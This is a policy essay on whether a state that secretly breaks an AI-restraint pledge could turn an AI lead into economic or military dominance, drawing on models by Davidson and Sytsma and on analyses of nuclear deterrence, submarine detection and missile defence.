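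A pledge of restraint would make this easier, because both states would know in advance what is forbidden. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed something similar in 2023, when he wrote that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that such a plan assumes other states can monitor dangerous progress and stop it in time. A pledge would therefore do little good if violations could not be detected.

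### Missed signs and false alarms

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival's AI project is hard to monitor because new algorithms are difficult to see, the work may be spread over many laboratories, and it may advance faster than analysts can follow. Spying can also provoke a crisis, particularly since agents who watch a project could steal from it.

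His example of a surprise is DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model from January 2025 that senior American officials said they had not expected. They learned about it because DeepSeek released it, but a cheating state would keep its model secret.

Arnold worries that the United States might miss a new Chinese model design and do nothing until it was too late. He also worries that it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack. A government that feared such an attack might strike first.

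False alarms can outnumber correct ones when cheating is rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival has a dangerous secret project. Suppose also that the intelligence service would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the project existed and 10% of the time if it did not. The chance of a correct alarm is then 4% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so about seven in ten alarms would be false.

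The government could wait for a second, independent source with the same error rates. If that source also raised the alarm, the chance that the project was real would rise from 30% to 77%. But the two sources would both detect a real project only 64% of the time, and waiting would give the cheating state more months to work.

In their reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence has these dangers, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They propose making AI projects easier to see, through inspections and regular talks, and escalating in small steps so that a mistaken first move need not start a war. David Abecassis had objected that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections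 give months to years.

Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of MAIM is reasonable for an open race but less convincing for a secret lead, because the threat of sabotage gives a cheating state another reason to hide. They want governments to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and they would treat a refusal to be open as evidence of bad intentions. This works only if the rival state knows there is a project to ask about.

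Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from trying, because a state that gives up its project ends up in much the same position as one that loses it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined state towards slower, less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defences. But a state that has already broken a pledge and built a secret site has shown that it will take the risk, so the attack itself probably matters more to the complying state than the threat does.

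An attack could be useful even if the damage were temporary. In the earlier example, with a steady pace and a threefold speed advantage, month 18 was too late for the United States to discover the project. Suppose that it also knocks out the Chinese site in month 23, when its own programme restarts, and that China needs a year to rebuild. The United States then makes up 23 months of work in less than eight, before the site reopens. Without the speed advantage, it would still be 11 months behind when China resumed.

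This assumes that the attack hits every important site and doesn't lead to a wider war. Copies of the model would probably survive elsewhere, so China would mainly lose the chips needed to run and improve it. If a well-known company were doing the forbidden work, the targets would be ordinary commercial data centres, perhaps near cities, so a government would need to be very sure of its evidence before attacking.

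### Preparing for a lead nobody has found

Restarting and sabotage both depend on discovering the lead in time. Theft usually does too, though someone like Hall may volunteer the secrets. A state that expects to miss some cheating would therefore need protection that works even against a project it doesn't know about.

Several RAND researchers recommend resilience, making a country harder to hurt and quicker to recover. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) borrow the idea from the Cold War, when measures that made each side less vulnerable helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threatening preventive war. According to another RAND paper, even a modest advantage in resilience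 could let a country that lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition that followed.

A complying state could use whatever AI the pledge allowed to fix weaknesses in its power grid and military networks, keep spare equipment, and practise running essential services without the internet. A secret Chinese or American hacking model would then do less damage, whether or not anyone had detected it. The state could also prepare to restart its own AI work by keeping a list of the chips it would take back and the engineers it would call. In the example with a steady pace and a threefold speed advantage, if preparation cut the five-month delay to one month, the last month in which discovering the secret project would still be useful would move from month 15 to month 19.

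Resilience helps less against a very large lead. A country can repair the flaws that its own AI can find, but a much better model might find others. The complying side would also struggle to prepare for a weapon it had not thought of.

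## Whether an AI lead could become economic dominance

A cheating state that kept its AI lead would still have to turn it into another kind of power to dominate its rival. It could do so without attacking anyone if its economy grew fast enough. If its factories, laboratories and data centres expanded much faster than the rest of the world's, it could eventually outspend every rival on anything it chose, including weapons.

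### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that an AI lead could become economic dominance, though he calls the argument speculative. He notes that under ordinary growth, the larger economy does not gain relative to the smaller one. If American output is eight times British output and both grow by 3% a year, American output will still be eight times as large in a century.

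AGI could change this by removing the limit on labour. A country can't use this year's income to double its workforce next year, but it could build chips and robots that do the same work. Their output would pay for more chips and robots, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

Davidson illustrates the effect with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

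*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years, and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. Suppose one economy is twice as large as another and starts out growing at 4% a year, while the smaller one grows at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
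| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 25, so the formula must stop holding before then, but by that point the larger economy could already be far ahead. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

As with AI capability, the same lead in years produces a larger gap in output when growth is faster. At 3% growth, an economy that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both economies later grow fast enough to double their output every two years, and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much.

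### Trade and the need for half the world economy

The formula treats each country as isolated from the others. When countries trade, they share the benefits of growth, and their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading while the other countries kept trading, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. A country with that share could refuse to trade and still pull ahead, which would give it a strong bargaining position.

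He thinks an AI leader might achieve economic dominance, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would be 8 to 3, and the United States would produce about 72% of the total. China's output is about a quarter of the rest of the world's, so the same growth would give it two thirds of the total. The comparison is generous to the AI leader, since Britain's rise took four centuries and only brought it to 8%.

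A bloc of countries could pass the halfway mark sooner. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output, though they would lose their majority if even Australia left.

A cheating state would have to outgrow the complying state and every country that kept trading with it, though not the whole world. This would be true whether China or the United States cheated.

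No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on many other suppliers. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a state might accept this if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster, or might avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually. *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the United States and China can already hurt each other, because China needs Nvidia's chips and Nvidia needs critical minerals from a market that China dominates.

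### Technology that spreads to rivals

Davidson finds another objection stronger. The leader has to invent new technology, but followers can copy it, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. Even a hint can help. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more time to think, and Davidson says this alone made similar models much easier to build. A rival can also buy a new robot and take it apart.

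He expects a lot of copying because AI is most valuable when it works with people, factories and raw materials, and no single country has most of these. In his example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to use existing German machines to make better robots. The new robots are in Germany, where they help build the next generation. If several American companies compete for the German business, the German manufacturers may even keep most of the profit.

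To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer, giving up income now for a larger share of world output later. Its current policy favors exports instead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could split the world's economies as the Industrial Revolution did, and lists technology exports among the ways to secure American dominance. If Davidson is right, those exports would also help other countries keep up.

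Copying might still be too slow for a follower with only human engineers, but a follower with AI almost as good as the leader's could use it to copy faster.

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls to leave authoritarian countries behind. China and its partners could try the same.

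A temporary economic lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would be very hard to overtake. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the new resources.

### What a delay would cost

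*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how much income countries lose by automating later than others. In its central scenario, rich economies automate their work over 15 years, until they grow by about 18% a year. Low- and middle-income countries outside China follow ten years later. After 25 years, average income in those countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

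The ten-year delay reflects high machine prices, low wages and unreliable electricity, so it doesn't apply to the United States and China, but the effect of a delay can be calculated the same way for them. At 18% growth, a ten-year delay costs a country about four fifths of the income it would otherwise have, whereas after a one-year delay the leader is only 18% richer than the follower. A one-year lead would produce a fivefold gap only if the leader's output grew fivefold in a year, and a hundredfold gap only if it doubled about every 55 days.

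These figures assume that the follower later goes through the same boom at the same pace. If the leader's boom ends, the follower can close the gap as it finishes its own, but the gap remains if growth stays fast.

A state that never joined the boom would lose much more. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, compares economies in which AI only assists people with economies in which it works autonomously. When AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, growth was at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045. Sytsma calculated that forgoing autonomous AI until then would make sense only if doing so brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times today's annual output. A state would therefore have a large economic motive to cheat even if it did not want to dominate anyone.

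### Sytsma's model of a widening gap

Davidson's formula makes growth depend on size alone. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modeled in more detail how an early lead might grow or fade. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a first-mover advantage that feedback within the economy keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The leader would then have the capacity for dominance, but Sytsma leaves open whether this would translate into political or military control.

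The model follows a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- Δ*x*, the technology gap: how much better the leader's AI is
- Δ*z*, the deployment gap: how much more the leader's economy uses AI
- Δ*h*, the hardware gap: how much more computing equipment the leader has to run it

All the gaps are on a logarithmic scale. A gap of 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The following equations give the yearly change in each gap:

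Change in Δ*x* = φ + λx × Δ*x* + β × (the smaller of Δ*z* and Δ*h*)

Change in Δ*z* = ξ + ρ × Δ*x* + λz × Δ*z* − τ × (the amount by which Δ*z* exceeds Δ*h*, if it does)

Change in Δ*h* = ψ + μ × Δ*y* + λh × Δ*h*

If investors respond quickly to new opportunities, the income gap Δ*y* equals Δ*x* + Δ*z*, or Δ*x* + Δ*h* when hardware is scarce. If investment is slow, existing capital has a 30% weight in the income gap and adjusts only gradually.

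| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's initial yearly gain in technology, deployment and hardware, which later fades | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (negative) or widens (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
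| β | How much using AI widely helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The most important number is λx. At −0.14, copying alone would halve the technology gap in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

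### When the gap widens without an explosion

A gap can widen even if λx is negative. Better AI leads more businesses to use it, and their experience helps developers improve the AI. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. Copying and a saturated market work against it. If hardware is plentiful and λx and λz are both negative, the gap widens when

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gap. In Sytsma's strong-loop case, β and ρ are both 0.9 and λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the gap widens. In another case, a "scaling wall" makes AI hard to improve further, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λx and λz are both −0.25. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the gap closes, with a half-life of about four years.

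Hardware complicates the test. A third case, which Sytsma calls a stable gap, has β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and both λx and λz at −0.15. The loop is stronger than the forces against it, 0.08 to 0.0225, so the gap should widen. It doesn't, because the leader runs out of chips and can't use its AI as widely as it would like. When hardware is scarce, the leader has to earn more income, buy chips with it and learn from the extra use. The gap then widens if

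βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the third case, μ is 0.05 and λh is −0.15, so the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015. The gap shrinks, but it would take about 30 years to halve.

The flywheel case also passes this test, with 0.09 against 0.02, but scarce hardware makes it much slower. Suppose the leader starts about 10% ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, and investment responds quickly. With unlimited hardware, its income would reach 100 times the follower's in about 4.5 years. If it has to buy hardware out of its income, as in Sytsma's case, reaching the same gap would take about 18.5 years.

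### The simulated rivalries

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. He recorded how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

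| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

About half of all runs reached the hundredfold gap. In about 20%, the two sides converged, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but still small, with the leader on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

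An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and these took about ten years on average. The remaining 82 runs reached the gap without one, by slower routes. In 80 of them, the leader kept spending extra income on extra hardware, and in the other two the flywheel was enough.

Sytsma then let the follower take countermeasures once the leader's income was five times its own. The tougher of his two policies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. The table shows how often this kept the gap below a hundredfold at year 20.

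| Strength of denial | Prevented with an explosion | Prevented without an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

When strong denial failed to stop an explosion case, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped, but even then strong denial prevented only about a quarter of explosion cases. A milder policy of limiting the leader's sales in other countries did much worse. At full strength, it prevented 0.8% of explosion cases and 19.3% of the others.

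### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The shares of runs reflect the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is above zero. With his other ranges, a positive λx always makes the gap widen, so he assumed an intelligence explosion in about that share of runs before the simulation began.

We can separate this assumption from the rest of the model. Out of 4,000 runs, about 2,500 should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them reached a hundredfold gap, or 78%. Only 82 of the other 1,500 did, or about 5%. A reader who keeps everything else in the model but has a different view of λx would get a very different answer:

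| Chance that λx is positive | Chance of a hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

In this model, the dispute about economic dominance therefore becomes a dispute about automated research, where estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion. λx also depends on copying, so it may not be positive even if the leader's research does explode. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats research and copying separately in its model of AI agreements. The follower starts six months behind and advances through both its own increasingly automated research and ideas that spread from the leader.

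The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from software progress that doubles efficiency every six months, a rate of 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. He assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the gain counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of that half stays out of the follower's reach. The extra progress is 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53 a year. If only a twentieth stayed out of reach, it would be about 0.1 a year.

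That calculation gives the speed at which the gap widens, but the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap. The calculation and the model agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The leader pulls away faster in the model than the estimate implies when the gap is larger than that, and more slowly when it is smaller. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became stronger as the gap grew, the gap might stop widening at some very large size.

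Denial also fails against an explosion partly because of how he models denial. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can make λx negative only if λx started below 0.06, which covers 12% of the positive range. The simulation doesn't include destroying the leader's data centres, which might reduce λx much more. The figures for cases without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

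Sytsma assumes in his model that AI can replace human labour completely. He shows that a decisive economic advantage is still possible without this assumption, though its timing would change. He doesn't model alliances, trade in goods, or loss of control over the AI. The model has only two sides, so it excludes the possibility that the follower joins a larger bloc, which was one of Davidson's main reasons to doubt that a leader would pull far ahead.

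### Better AI and a richer economy

In all of Sytsma's runs, the leader starts level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. In reality, the country with the best AI technology might be behind in deployment or hardware. The CFR article argues that a country can adopt AI quickly without developing the best models. The United States came 24th in a Microsoft study of how many people used generative AI in late 2025, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were near the top. However, Microsoft counted users, and widespread chatbot use may add less to economic output than a few automated factories.

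China might have the advantage in deploying AI even if the United States had better AI. China generates twice as much electricity and already has many industrial robots, so its factories could add new ones more easily. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulated both economies and found that the United States kept its lead in output when AI worked as a tool for people. When AI worked independently, growth depended more on how many agents a country had and how capable they were, and China had great potential to catch up on both.

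Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than developers have improved it. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, cited by CFR, 27% did not use AI and only 7% used it significantly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that electricity, too, took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. People who expect faster change reply that AGI could solve the problems that slow its own adoption, such as reorganising a company or training its staff. That may be true of office work, but even a very good AI can't do physical work until someone has built the robots and connected the power.

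### What a hidden project could use

Sytsma doesn't discuss secrecy, but his equations suggest which kinds of growth a cheating state could hide. The flywheel needs millions of people or machines to use the AI. Reinvestment needs a rise in income large enough to pay for more data centres. Both would show up in electricity use, construction and trade long before the leader was 100 times as rich. A state might pass off an extra percentage point of annual growth as good management, but over two years that would make it only about 2% richer.

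The inference is that a hidden lead would have to rely mainly on the research feedback, λx, and on the fact that the complying state is holding back. In the model, we can represent this by removing the terms for deployment and reinvestment from the technology equation and keeping the leader's yearly gain, φ, for as long as the secret lasts. With φ at 0.5, the middle of Sytsma's range, the cheating state's technology after two years would be:

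| λx | Cheating state's technology compared with the complying state's |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 2.4 times as good |
| 0 | 2.7 times as good |
| 0.10 | 3.0 times as good |
| 0.50 | 5.6 times as good |

After those two years, the cheating state would be hardly richer than before. If its project were small and φ were 0.1, its technology would be only 1.4 times as good, even with the strongest feedback.

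Secrecy does give the cheating state one advantage. A project that sells nothing avoids most of the copying that Davidson considered so hard to prevent, so λx should be higher until the state starts to sell products or build factories abroad.

A company with an AI lead would need time to build physical capital. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the stock of factories, machines and other physical capital could double in about a year. He considers a company that has $1 trillion of the world's $400 trillion in capital and nine months before others match its AI. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, it would have to double its capital every month. He first thought this unlikely, but later found it more plausible because the company's AI might already have improved far beyond AGI when the nine months began.

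A state would start with much more capital. If capital is divided between countries roughly as output is, the United States has a quarter of the world's capital and China a fifth. If its capital doubled every year while the rest of the world's stayed constant, the United States would match everyone else combined in about 19 months, and China would do so in two years. The complying state would see the building work during that time and could restart its own AI, buy from the leader's competitors or join a trade embargo. At one doubling a month, the United States would need about seven weeks and China two months, which is less time than most governments would need to agree on a response.

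## Whether an AI lead could become military dominance

A state that cheated on a pledge to restrain AI could dominate its rival without outgrowing it, if AI let the state win a war or frighten the rival into giving in. But the United States and China each have nuclear missiles that can destroy cities on the other side of the world in about half an hour, and the pledge would leave those missiles in place.

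### The claim that nuclear weapons would not be enough

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even that obstacle. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers advancing military technology by a century in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

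Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence could probably destroy a nuclear arsenal before anyone used it. Amadori and colleagues list the methods that he and others who share this view propose, mainly hacking command systems, missile defence, mass-produced autonomous weapons and entirely new weapons. Aschenbrenner also suggests sensors that find submarines and mobile missiles, and others expect AI to plan campaigns better than any general.

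The Gulf War comparison leaves out the step of turning a technological lead into military forces. The coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them, so its lead was in equipment it already had. A state that trained a superintelligence would at first have the same ships, missiles and soldiers as before.

### The American and Chinese arsenals

Nuclear deterrence lasts only as long as each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about AI's effect on deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could try to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, cut the links between leaders and weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. They think AI will help with all three, but probably not enough to make an attack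 safe for the attacker.

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. The United States has about 3,700 in its usable stockpile, more than 1,700 of them deployed, according to The News. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be about a quarter of the current American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

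China keeps most of its warheads in storage and may have no more than 34 on missiles or with other operational forces. But it is making itself harder to disarm. It has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and is developing an early-warning system that could let it launch them before an attack landed.

If China were the cheating state, it would have a harder task than the United States. The United States has 400 missiles in silos. Aiming two warheads at each would take 800 warheads, which is more than China has, and attacking submarines and bomber bases would take still more. China would therefore have to rely much more on hacking, missile defence or weapons that do not yet exist.

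### Destroying 600 warheads

Suppose a state has 600 warheads, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, six would survive, and the chance that none would survive is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.88% per warhead.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the stronger a country's missile defence, the less thorough its first strike needs to be. In the paper's example, a defence that stopped 90% of the surviving warheads would raise the chance of escaping retaliation from 0.2% to 55%.

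| Chance of destroying each warhead | Survivors stopped by missile defence | Average number that land | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 6 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.06 | 94% |

Real warheads do not survive independently of one another, because they share submarines, roads and a chain of command. Suppose the attacker also has a 10% chance of disabling the command system so that nobody can launch anything. Without missile defence, the average number of usable surviving warheads falls only from 6 to 5.4, but the chance of having none rises from 0.2% to about 10%.

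In the extreme case, the whole attack depends on one AI system to identify every target. If the system has a 99% chance of working perfectly and a 1% chance of failing completely, the attacker will probably destroy all 600 warheads but has a 1% chance of facing all of them. The average number of survivors is still six. An attacker therefore can't judge the risk from its average success rate. It has to know which failures would happen together, and it can't learn that by practising.

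The number of warheads ready to launch also matters. If China could respond promptly only with the 34 it may have deployed, a 99% chance of destroying each one would give the attacker a 71% chance of destroying them all. The attacker would still have to destroy nearly 600 more in storage before China could load them. China could address this weakness without better AI by keeping more warheads on its missiles, though that would increase the risk of an accident.

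The number of surviving weapons needed to deter an attack is a political question. Winter-Levy describes one school that holds that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, because retaliation with the remaining 10% would still be catastrophic. Another school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. An attacker from the second school might accept odds that the first would find unacceptable, particularly if it thought the alternative was domination by its rival.

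### Hacking the command system

AI is already good at finding weaknesses in software, but a nuclear command network is a much harder target. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American network, which run on different frequencies and software. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He says a cyberattack on communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back. He recommends keeping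 these systems strictly separate from outside networks.

The attacker couldn't test its software on the real network. It could build a copy, but the copy would be only as accurate as its spies' knowledge of a very secret system. The attacker would also have to maintain its access until the day of the attack, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might conclude that a first strike was coming.

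Some states have prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership is dead. These arrangements make it less likely that one hack would disable everything, the most dangerous case in the warhead example.

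### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might still find one by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which can sometimes show the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale adds that satellite lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. These methods give only brief glimpses, so underwater drones would then have to follow the submarine.

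AI could also improve the sensors. In an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. In ten years, sensing would make a century of progress at the earlier rate, while the United States was still putting its next class of submarines into service. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures could lead to better detectors. Researchers are using AI to search for such a material, but had not confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared.

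The attacker would then have to manufacture the sensors and drones, spread them over millions of square miles and keep them working, some of them in waters its rival patrols. The rival could jam or destroy them, or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast would look much weaker if sensing advanced ten times as fast.

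Geography also affects how easily submarines can be tracked. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines can sail straight into the open ocean. China tends to keep its submarines near home, where it can protect them with its own sensors. Fearon relays a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, states could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could reach them.

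Missiles on trucks are probably more vulnerable to AI. Satellites already collect more pictures than human analysts can study, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so AI developers have good images to train on. An attacker could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it wouldn't need the exact position. If AI narrowed that area, the attacker would need fewer warheads.

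The defender can use cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, hiding launchers in tunnels, building decoys or moving at night. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's, which matters for a state that has kept a pledge. But they need to be in place before the attack, and the state may not know that its old countermeasures have stopped working.

AI can also help militaries hide their forces. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes underwater drones that could imitate a missile submarine, and fake images that might seem to come from an attacker's own satellites. It expects any lead in the contest between hiding and finding to be brief and hard to measure. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports a similar view from RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine"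 that makes a first strike less reliable.

### Missile defence

A long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. AI could predict its path faster, help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors, but missile defense would still require a huge number of interceptors.

Missile interceptors have always cost too much. In Pimpale's illustration, it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, but only for the country with the best AI. He argues that the defence would win if interceptors cost $100,000 each.

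Reaching that price would require a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same cost as the missile, and the defence would probably need several interceptors for each missile and its decoys.

Even a tenfold cost reduction looks difficult on Pimpale's own evidence. He examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending and administration about 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% goes mainly on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall to between a fifth and a third of their present level.

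Some production costs might fall that far. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars. The manufacturer sells so few that the price of each one has to cover a large share of the design and testing. A state that ordered thousands could spread that cost over many more devices.

Current plans for missile defence are far from providing full protection. SIPRI reports a cost estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence system. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

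A perfect missile shield wouldn't stop every nuclear attack. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo designed to cross oceans, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's country in advance. The attacker would therefore also need to guard its ports and borders.

### Drones, new weapons and better plans

AI can already help drones recognise targets and keep flying when an enemy jams their radio links. It could also coordinate far more drones than human controllers could, but the drones still have to be manufactured. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026 and that Chinese manufacturers will make 8 to 15 million. The United States has the best AI of the three countries but makes the fewest drones. An American plan from December 2025 calls for 300,000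 military drones by 2027.

Ferguson blames the lack of drones for what he considers an American defeat in the 2026 war with Iran. If he is right, the United States had a large lead in AI but could not use it against a much weaker country. Others may blame the outcome on politics or the war's aims.

Aschenbrenner goes far beyond these drones, imagining millions or billions of mouse-sized machines slipping into a country to find and sabotage its nuclear forces. Ukraine showed that part of this is possible when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields with them. But mouse-sized machines would need power for long journeys and some way to get into guarded bases. The attacker would also have to get enough of them into place without one being caught.

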